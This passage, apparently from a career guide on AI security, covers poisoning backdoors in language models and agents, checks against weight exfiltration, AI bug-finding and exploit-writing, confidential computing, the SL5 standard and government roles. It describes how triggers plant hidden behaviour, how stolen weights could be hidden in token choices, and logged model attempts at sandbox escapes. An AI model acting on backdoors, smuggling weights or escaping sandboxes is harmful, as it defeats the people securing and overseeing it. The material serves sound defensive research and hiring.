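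In a later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled.

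The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's machines.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with a company's file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
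| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The team ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted a success if it misbehaved at least once. The largest model did so on 92.7% of requests, which implies an average success rate of at least 8% per run. That rate is still alarming for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

Normal testing would not have revealed the problem. On a standard set of clean requests, the poisoned agents never ran the attacker's command. After their first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Poison written as ordinary prose generally worked better than poison that imitated conversations with an AI, and it contains fewer signs for a filter to detect.

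Success rose with model size, which is worrying for frontier models, but a different experiment suggests the opposite. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted a bias towards certain answers and then trained the models to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two experiments used different poisons and different training afterwards, and even the larger models were tiny by frontier standards, so nobody can safely extrapolate from them to a model hundreds of times larger.

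Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that checking training examples one at a time can miss a backdoor. A model trained only on a few poisoned examples sometimes failed to learn the trigger, because the examples didn't make clear what caused the strange behaviour. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task, the model reliably learned the trigger from the difference between the two groups. A security analyst who tested suspicious files separately, as one might with malicious software, would have judged them safe.

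Scanning the finished model has limits too. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a scanner that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger. The scanner detected two of four models with explicit triggers but none of 18 models whose poison affected a whole task and needed no trigger. The poisoned models' median suspicion score was lower than the clean models'.

### Checking that nobody has altered a running model

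A company can check whether anyone has changed a weights file by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint with the original's. This doesn't prove that a server answering customers uses that file, or that it sends only the model's answers. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary replies.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a check for weight exfiltration. A model usually picks its next token at random from the likely ones, using a random number generator that starts from a value called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same weights and seed can repeat the calculation to see which token the model should have picked.

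When four tokens are equally likely, an intruder who can choose among them can send two bits of stolen data with each choice, and the reply will still read naturally. A trusted server that knows the seed can work out which of the four is correct, so any other choice is evidence of tampering. The intruder can still hide a little data because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. The researchers spent much of their effort measuring how much of this variation to allow.

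They tested the method on open-weight models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an intruder trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic for stolen data. If a server sends out a terabyte a day, hiding a one-terabyte model in the replies would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million honest items checked, while the main text gives it as 0.01%, or 100 per million.

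The check is practical because a model can process existing text three to ten times faster than it can write new text. A full cryptographic proof would require less trust in the second server, but would take hundreds or thousands of seconds per token even for older models. Keri Warr, who co-wrote the paper, works at Anthropic, which has a prototype that addresses the same problem by checking that answers come from a particular set of weights.

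This method cannot find a backdoor that an attacker planted during training. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents would pass every check because their answers do come from the weights their developer chose to run. A company therefore needs people who can examine how it made a model as well as people who can verify what it is running.

### What Mythos changed

Finding flaws in software is a large part of offensive security, and AI has made it much easier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of these to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and rates 180 of them as high severity. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about two thirds of them with Mythos or other models. AI therefore found roughly four in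 five of the bugs fixed that month.

The model was only partly responsible for this result. Mozilla's experiments with older models had produced too many false alarms to be useful. Its engineers then built a system in which a model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and discards any it cannot reproduce. This system was already working with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, before they got Mythos. The April count also partly reflects a one-off clearing of old bugs, including some that had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. Published counts from later months are not comparable because Mozilla has changed how it lists the bugs it finds internally (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

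Mozilla's staff still help decide which parts of the code to search, sort the results, and write and review the repairs. More than 100 people contributed code. Outside researchers had earlier found several ways to escape Firefox's protective "sandbox" using the same type of flaw, so Mozilla had changed the browser's design to rule out the whole type. Mozilla saw in its logs that the models tried this kind of escape many times and failed.

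Models also still have difficulty judging how serious a flaw is. By May 2026, Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers examined 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating, according to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Mythos rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, but independent scoring and the software's maintainers agreed on only one.

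One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, which companies use to run long automated processes. Mythos rated it critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. That kind of information depends on how people install and use the software, and often isn't in the code.

Human review has become the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a total of over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. A month later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed.

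That comparison is somewhat unfair, since maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that Anthropic's public list leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes, which is harder to explain away.

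Models have also become good at turning flaws into working attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this was what most concerned Anthropic's staff about Mythos. In an Anthropic test on 50 known Firefox flaws, Mythos succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security points out that every attempt began with a crash somebody had already found, and that the test removed the browser's sandbox and other defences. Even so, researchers whose main skill is turning crashes into attacks now face cheap competition from models.

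AI will probably take longer to replace people on the problems described earlier in this section. Mozilla's system works well because a crash is clear evidence of a bug, so a model can try thousands of ideas and check which ones succeeded. A backdoor with an unknown trigger gives no such signal, so someone still has to imagine what an attacker might have wanted and design an experiment to reveal it.

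### Employers and access

| Type of employer | Example | Work relevant to this field |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Measuring how well models find and exploit flaws |
| Security firm | Irregular | Developing and selling protections for AI companies |
| University | Radboud University | Recovering weights from a chip's radiation |
| Non-profit | Palisade Research | Removing a model's safety training to show that it is possible |
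| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Training models on poisoned data |

The main practical difference between researchers at AI companies and those at universities is access to models and computing power. Company researchers can study a frontier model directly, including its weights and training data. University researchers usually have to work on small or open-weight models and argue that the results apply to frontier models, which is the weak point of several experiments above. But they can choose their own questions and publish results that embarrass a company.

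Joint projects partly solve this problem. Souly and colleagues, for example, came from the UK institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. People at security firms also contribute to policy research. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### Routes into the work

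The public record of these careers is mostly the names and affiliations on papers, which show where people worked but rarely what they studied first. It still shows that some came to this work from machine learning and others from offensive security.

In 2023, Javier Rando published work with Florian Tramèr on planting backdoors through the human feedback that companies use to train models. In 2025 he was a lead contributor to the study of 250 documents, while holding posts at both ETH Zurich and Anthropic. By October 2026 he was at Anthropic and helping to supervise the project on poisoned agents, whose researchers included Xinyan Hu of the University of California, Berkeley. Roy Rinberg of Harvard worked with a co-author at Anthropic on verifying a model's answers. The co-author connected the project to a company that might use it.

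Others started in security. Lejla Batina of Radboud University, a co-author of *Kraken*, led earlier work that first used power analysis, a method for attacking cryptographic devices, to extract neural-network weights. Frederik Braun manages Firefox's application security team and has contributed to web security standards. He co-wrote Mozilla's account of its bug-finding system, which his colleagues built on top of their existing testing tools. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and now heads Palisade.

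Short research fellowships are the most visible training route. Rinberg and two of his co-authors were in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), and the poisoned-agents paper's first four authors, including Hu, were in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Both groups wrote their papers with Anthropic staff, which gave them evidence of their ability to show future employers. 80,000 Hours also recommends the Astra and SPAR fellowships to people early in their careers.

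It says security professionals have the easier route, because they can teach themselves the AI knowledge that most of these jobs need, while security skills take years to develop. This is probably true of jobs that defend AI systems with familiar methods, but it is less convincing for the research described here. The poisoned-agents team had to train language models from scratch and then through several further stages, which is hard to learn from a few months of reading.

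### How rare these people are

Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who combine these skills. 80,000 Hours says that the combination of security skills and AI expertise is relatively rare even inside frontier companies, but gives no number. Chaver's headcount can't be used as an estimate, because it includes many people who have only one of the two skills. She lists security engineers from frontier AI companies, large cloud providers or national security among the field's main shortages, along with people who have deep experience of machine-learning systems.

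The papers are weak evidence that the group is small. Carlini, now at Anthropic, worked on the 2024 extraction of commercial models' weights, both poisoning experiments that planted backdoors, and Anthropic's tests of how well models write exploits. That overlap could also be due to one unusually productive researcher or the choice of papers. It would be better to measure how long companies' research positions stay open and how many qualified people apply, but companies rarely publish either figure.

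## Security work at cloud providers, data centres and chipmakers

Frontier developers rent a lot of their computing power from cloud providers and buy chips that others design, so they depend on those companies for much of their security. University researchers can show that a chip's radiation reveals a model's weights, for example, but only the companies that design the chips and run the data centres can stop the leak. Anthropic has to protect its weights across several clouds, and a thief needs a weakness in only one. A cloud provider can also be a competitor. Google sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud while developing its own.

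### Who controls each layer

On an ordinary server, whoever supplies the machine can read anything in its memory, as the AI company Cohere's *Security Model* explains. Encrypting the weights file on disk doesn't solve this, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged them not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need. (Pattern Labs is now called Irregular.)

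Confidential computing, the practical alternative, uses hardware features to keep data encrypted or isolated while a machine processes it, even from the machine's operator. A developer using it still has to trust some companies, but fewer.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What they could do on an ordinary machine | Does the developer still have to trust them with confidential computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
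| Chip | The designer and the factory | Build in a hidden way around other protections | Yes |
| Firmware | The chip designer and the server maker | Switch off protections before other software loads | Yes, for the chip's own firmware |
| Server software | The cloud provider | Read weights in memory | No |
| Network | The cloud provider and telecoms companies | Copy passing data | No, if the traffic is encrypted |
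| Building | The data-centre operator | Open a machine and attach equipment | Yes |
| Cloud management software | The cloud provider | Copy, reconfigure or shut down a machine | Only to keep the service running |

The same company often controls both the building and the server software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the chipmaker AMD's version of the technology, explains that even then, a customer trusts the company only as the physical host, not as the operator of the software. A hacker who takes over the cloud provider's software should therefore learn nothing about the weights, but a technician who can open the server might learn something.

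### How confidential computing works

On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the process has five steps, most of which Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes:

1. When Nvidia makes a chip, it fuses a secret signing key into the silicon. No software can read the key, and neither can the chip's own firmware.
2. As the server starts, the hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that loads. Changing a single character of that software would change the fingerprint.
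3. The chip uses its secret key to sign a report on its state. The server's main processor (CPU) supplies a similar report, because the weights pass through it on their way to the chip.
4. A remote service checks both signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. Engineers call this remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, a key server sends the key that decrypts the weights into the protected memory. Until then, the server holds only an encrypted file, according to another Nvidia account.

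An administrator who copies the protected memory of a running server gets only encrypted data, and so does a hacker who has taken over the operating system. Someone who replaces the approved program with one that saves a copy of the weights never receives the decryption key.

But attestation only establishes which program loaded; it does not check whether that program is safe. An approved program will pass even if it has a flaw that lets a customer read its memory, and a thief can use that flaw to take the weights. An insider can also take them by getting a malicious program onto the approved list. A company therefore still needs to review code carefully. It also needs to protect backups and any other copies of the weights outside the protected memory.

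The guarantee is also vulnerable to physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* warns that someone with specialised equipment and possession of a running machine can break it. AMD has begun to address this with firmware that checks for one kind of memory tampering at startup. Extracting a chip's signing key would be especially damaging, because the attacker could impersonate the chip and have the weights sent to a machine of their choice.

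RAND's study of model weights strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, but with stricter conditions than most customers set. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic list them, the hardware must resist physical attacks and generate and store the encryption key itself, and auditors must approve and sign the code in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the developer of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't read them directly.

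### What the protection costs in speed

Companies are unlikely to use protection that makes their chips much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from good results, but they also report the bad ones.

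| Work | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one chip, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four chips, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight chips, adapted software | About 3% |
| Answering requests on one chip, standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Calculations inside the chip run at full speed, but communication with it is slower. Each instruction from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer when it travels through an encrypted channel. In one test, a program sent 181 instructions at every step, and the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. With several chips, encrypting the traffic between them adds a delay that software can't remove.

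The loss also depends on the length of the answer, because most of the extra work happens while the model processes the prompt. On eight chips, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is accurate only as a best case. Its own table for the newer B300 chip shows losses of between 1.0% and 7.5%, averaging just under 4%, and only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. A 4% loss is still a small sacrifice for keeping a cloud provider's staff away from the weights.

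Training is harder. A 13% delay would stretch a 90-day training run to almost 102 days, and the 10–13% range excludes Asad and Grunseid's test with FP8, a compact number format that speeds up training. In that test, each step took 24% longer. They also used only one server, while frontier companies train on thousands of machines. On the hardware they tested, confidential computing blocks the usual direct route between a chip's memory and the network, so data takes a slower path through the CPU. They did not measure that slowdown.

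Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. That would reduce the problem within a rack, but a frontier training run needs many racks.

### The SL5 standard

Commercial confidential computing falls well short of what a company would need to defend against a state's top-priority operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes those needs in detail. It is a preliminary draft from Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, whose technical track now has 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

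The draft covers only the requirements that take years to prepare. A company would also need most of the controls in existing government standards for highly secure systems. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to, so anything that takes longer than six months to prepare has to be in place before that decision.

The main requirement is a network with no outside connections, on which the company would develop, train and use its most sensitive models. Within it, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave would have to be in a single building and run only code the company has tested and signed, so researchers could not write and try out programs there. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted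 drives.

This would be a big change for a company that trains one model across several data centres, since those sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be impossible under their rule. They speculate that some forms of it might work if staff carried updates between sites once a day.

The network would also have no public-facing systems, so a company could use an SL5 model for its own research but could not sell access to it from there in the usual way. This restriction makes more sense for the draft's main example, a company close to automating AI research, which may earn more from using its best model than from selling access to it.

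The buildings would follow American government rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. They would generally have no windows, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. Interlocking doors would stop anyone from following a colleague in. At least two people with the company's highest level of vetting would be present at all times, and they would have to escort everyone else, including a technician replacing a broken part.

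Racks that handle the most sensitive weights would need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. This would make the radiation attack from the previous section far harder to carry out from outside the rack.

The requirements for chips go beyond what companies can buy today. An AI chip would have to block the CPU from its memory by itself, whereas Blackwell's isolation depends partly on a protected CPU. It would also need defences against physical tampering, which commercial chipmakers exclude from their security guarantees. And it would have to prevent someone from combining harmless operations into a harmful one. For example, a program may have permission to copy data into a buffer and to send a buffer out, but doing both could leak the weights.

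Chip designers have to settle security features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. A company that asks for them after the chip goes on sale has to wait for a later generation. Buildings are less constrained, but adding shielding to a working data centre is still much harder than designing it in.

The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time, whether encryption can secure long-distance links against a leading state, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. It also expresses doubt that private background checks are good enough. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the draft does not settle how much assurance that would provide. No government has adopted the draft, and the experts it acknowledges do not necessarily endorse it.

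### A national sprint

The SL5 standard would help companies that want this level of protection, but it can't make companies pay for it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of model weights, doubts that they will, arguing that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Nevo also cites the competitive disadvantage that Ladish and Anthropic describe.

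Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year programme covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as attack exercises. Government laboratories have anti-tamper technology that they have been reluctant to share, and Nevo wants agencies to license or release some of it to chip companies. The Department of Commerce would trace AI components from factory to data centre, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with them.

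Work on the buildings would start with a study of whether existing sites could be converted. The government would then fund small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, so that engineers could fix problems cheaply. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

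The pilots could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. Moving the model there would give useful but incomplete protection, because a spy may already have copied the weights, and the researchers who trained the model would still know how they did it.

Both proposals aim to make SL5 available without forcing anyone to use it immediately. This avoids much of the argument about slowing AI development, but a government could spend billions on secure buildings that AI companies find too inconvenient to use. Thiergart said in 2025 that moving frontier engineers to the desert to work beside a data centre would be extremely hard, because none of them want to go. The SL5 draft partly addresses this by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links.

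### The jobs

Hardware and firmware security engineers design the parts of a chip that store keys, check software at startup and isolate memory. They work at chipmakers, at cloud companies that design their own chips, and at specialist firms. Vidhya Krishnan, a lead hardware architect for Nvidia's confidential computing, has worked on graphics chips for most of her career, according to Nvidia's *Vidhya Krishnan*. Her background suggests that the job requires detailed knowledge of chips, which would take a security engineer years to acquire.

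Cloud isolation engineers keep each customer's work separate from other customers and from the cloud provider's own staff. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its operators cannot access a customer's running machine. It also put this promise in its service terms and had an outside firm check the design. Isolation engineers also decide which attested programs may receive which keys, and remove access routes that support staff once used to fix problems.

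Some of the most useful engineers in this area may think of themselves as performance specialists. Asad and Grunseid cut the performance loss from confidential computing on one chip from over 35% to under 1%, mainly by moving a slow copying task into the background. A loss that small gives a company little reason to switch the protection off. Engineers doing this work lack some of their usual tools, because confidential computing disables detailed measurements that could reveal what the chip is doing.

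Physical security designers plan the doors, alarms, shielding and protected cables of a data centre. This work is harder for an AI data centre than for a secure office because the racks need large amounts of power and cooling, and every pipe or cable that enters a shielded room is a possible route for signals to escape. Someone from defence construction would know the rules for secure rooms but might never have applied them to a building that uses as much electricity as a town.

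Supply-chain assurance staff check that equipment is genuine and that nobody has altered it. They keep records of suppliers, write security requirements into contracts, and make sure those requirements also bind the suppliers' own suppliers. They may examine parts with X-rays or electrical tests. Under the SL5 draft, companies would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that a chip rejects unsigned firmware.

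Testing a sample of chips works well for finding a design flaw, because every chip has it, but much less well for catching an attacker who alters only a few. If someone has tampered with 10 of 10,000 chips, and staff test 200 at random with a method that never misses tampering, they have only an 18% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Testing 2,000 raises the chance to 89% but costs ten times as much. This is why the draft also asks for security checks at the factory and on the people who develop the hardware.

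The acknowledgements in the SL5 draft give some idea of the employers beyond the largest companies. Those thanked include the security chief of the cloud company Fluidstack and the chief executives of the smaller companies ZeroRISC, Tinfoil and Lucid Computing.

### Checking where chips are

Location-verification engineers build systems that estimate where an AI chip is. These systems are mainly meant to enforce American export controls, since smugglers move restricted chips to China and other countries. They could also make a stolen frontier model harder to run, because a thief needs suitable chips and smuggling is one way to get them, but they don't protect weights on a legitimate server. The same methods could help countries check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

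The leading method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes no more than 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. For a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because the signal can't travel any faster.

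The method depends on keeping the chip's key secret. If a smuggler could extract the key and copy it to a computer in Singapore, that computer could respond in the chip's place. Slow or indirect network connections also make chips that are where they should be look too distant, so the system needs many servers in the right places and people to investigate suspicious results.

In *Tracking AI Chips*, researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, judged this approach the most practical when combined with physical inspections. They thought it would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that its serious limitations had received too little attention. They recommended that an independent, government-certified organisation run the servers, because a chipmaker has a conflict of interest when it reports on its own customers.

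Nvidia already has a version of location tracking for AI chips, which measures network delay instead of using GPS. Customers can choose whether to install it, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026, the Senate was considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill.

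The American semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's existing product makes his account easier to believe than the association's objection.

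Location verification also shows how policy research can create engineering work. Chaver traces the idea from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which first promoted it publicly, to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then to Nvidia's product.

### Compared with a job at an AI company

Chaver considers security work at a frontier AI company the most direct way to help, but says it focuses on urgent, short-term needs. She hopes people with hardware experience will develop protections for data centres instead of new monitoring software for AI companies. Fewer people can develop data centre protections, and an AI company can't build a secure chip by hiring more software engineers.

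The best argument for infrastructure work is that one improvement can protect many developers. Nvidia announced that Apple uses Nvidia's confidential computing on Google's cloud for some of its AI features. Apple wants to protect its users' privacy, but the same hardware can protect a frontier model's weights. Customers who want privacy therefore help pay for security that AI companies might not have funded alone.

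An improvement only helps if developers use it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip engineer builds a feature that reduces the risk of theft at each developer using it by a fifth as much as an additional security engineer there would. The chip engineer does twice as much good as one security engineer if ten developers use the feature, but only 60% as much if three do.

Commercial customers may also demand less security than frontier AI needs. A hospital that sends patient records to the cloud wants to keep out hackers and curious administrators, but it probably won't pay extra for a chip that resists a foreign intelligence service with access to the building. Chaver sees a large gap between what the market wants and what SL5 requires, though she thinks commercial products are worthwhile when they make the eventual solution cheaper or better. To save money, managers may therefore remove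 the tamper protection an engineer adds to a chip.

AI companies can narrow this gap by demanding more from their suppliers. Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, called confidential computing "the control that protects the control" in the summary of a June conference talk. He argued that AI models will give defenders a lasting advantage by finding flaws before software ships, but that attackers would gain the advantage if the weights of such a model leaked. Someone on an AI company's security team who can negotiate requirements with Nvidia before a chip's design is final could have as much influence on the chip as one of its designers.

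Large infrastructure companies have other drawbacks. Much of their security work has little connection to frontier AI, so a candidate needs to ask which team a job is on and whose models it protects. New chips take years to reach customers, so protections built into them could arrive after dangerous models do. A flaw in a widely used protection can also expose everyone who relies on it at once. For this reason, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between buildings, but a developer can't easily combine two companies' chips to guard against a flaw in one. Nvidia does have competitors, including AMD, whose Helios system VentureBeat describes as an alternative based on open standards.

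For an experienced chip or firmware engineer, giving up a rare speciality to do general security work at an AI company is probably worse than these drawbacks. A cloud security engineer has a harder choice, because the same skills are useful at both AI companies and cloud providers. The engineer would almost certainly work on protecting frontier models at an AI company, but only on some teams at a cloud provider. However, the right cloud team may protect several developers' weights at once.

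## Government and intelligence jobs that protect AI

A company can search its own logs and meeting rooms, but it can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, get a court order for a stranger's bank records or arrest anyone. OpenAI found the hidden recorder itself, but it could hardly have discovered that a Saudi military official paid for the engineer's family to leave the country, as prosecutors allege.

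Governments also know things about attackers that no victim can learn from its own network. An agency that has watched a hacking group for years may know which company the group will try next. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist expertise.

Government vetting is also more thorough. Investigators can check an applicant against intelligence records, and some agencies require a polygraph, which US law bars most private employers from using. In 2025, Nevo proposed that federal agencies design a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. He thought this might require exceptions to employment law and cited the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

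Officials have decades of experience defending networks against states, with mixed results. Organisations with access to this expertise still suffered the thefts of F-35 designs and the suspected Chinese breaches of late 2026.

### The American agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to help defend AI systems against foreign states, and in 2024 the centre published guidance on deploying such systems securely. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that by late 2026 the agency was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing them down. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. He also wrote that the administration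 had rejected or pulled back several models, but he did not name the models or his sources.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. That year its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could together let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In late 2026, AI companies reported their cryptographic discoveries to both CAISI and the NSA.

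The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks, publishes warnings and helps companies that attackers have broken into. In September 2026 it joined the NSA and the FBI in warning about Chinese distillation of American models, which the agencies called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Because the warning was public, any company could use it, but it couldn't contain much that the attackers didn't already know.

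The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. Its agents interview employees whom foreign intelligence services have approached, investigate thefts and build cases for prosecutors. The armed forces have their own investigators, such as the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, who look into spying on military programmes and on the companies that supply them. An AI company with defence contracts will probably hear from these investigators more often than one without.

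Former officials doubt that these services pay enough attention to AI. At a House hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said at the same hearing that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because counterterrorism drew resources away from it after 2001, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

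The table gives the usual requirements, which vary between posts.

| Body | Protective work | Typical background | Clearance and citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Testing models, tracking state hackers, checking cryptography | Mathematics, reverse engineering, signals intelligence | US citizens; Top Secret and a polygraph |
| CAISI | Testing models with developers, writing standards | Machine learning, security testing | Mostly US citizens; clearance for some posts |
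| CISA | Warnings, advice, help after a breach | Incident response, network defence | US citizens; Secret or Top Secret for many posts |
| FBI | Investigating spies and thieves, warning their targets | Investigation, law, computing, languages | US citizens; Top Secret and a polygraph |
| Military counterintelligence | Briefing suppliers, investigating spying on defence work | Military service, investigation | US citizens; usually Top Secret |
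| UK AI Security Institute | Testing safeguards, researching attacks | Machine learning, software engineering | Basic checks, higher for some posts; some foreign nationals eligible |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Advice, help after serious attacks | Security engineering, intelligence | British citizens; usually the highest level of vetting |

### Britain and elsewhere

Britain divides the work between a research institute and an intelligence agency. The AI Security Institute, in the government's science and technology department, employs researchers who test developers' models and study attacks on them. Its staff helped show that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and can use GCHQ's secret intelligence about attackers.

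The institute's looser nationality rules let it hire internationally, which matters in machine learning. The disadvantage is that some of its researchers can't read intelligence on which attacks states are using.

Japan set up an AI safety institute in 2024, and France has a strong national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, but neither country has AI companies the size of OpenAI or Anthropic to protect. China has leading AI companies, and its government is more heavy-handed. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

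### How clearances work

A security clearance is a government's formal approval for a person to see classified information. The United States has three levels, based on the harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The most sensitive intelligence is also divided into compartments. Even someone with the right level can see only what their job requires.

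An agency or approved contractor must sponsor anyone who applies for a US security clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign relatives. Investigators check the answers and, for Top Secret, interview people who know the applicant. An official then decides whether anything suggests that the person could be disloyal, careless or open to blackmail. In late 2024, a Top Secret clearance for a contractor took about eight months on average. After approval, the government keeps running automated checks for new arrests or financial trouble.

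Only US citizens can hold a full security clearance. The government sometimes gives a foreigner with rare skills limited access to classified information, up to the Secret level. AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so the person who best understands a threatened system may not be allowed to read a classified warning about it. Having relatives abroad doesn't disqualify a citizen, but it can lengthen the investigation.

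A company also needs government approval to keep classified documents in its own offices. Approval depends on its building, its managers and any foreign owners. Without it, the company's cleared employees have to read the documents somewhere else.

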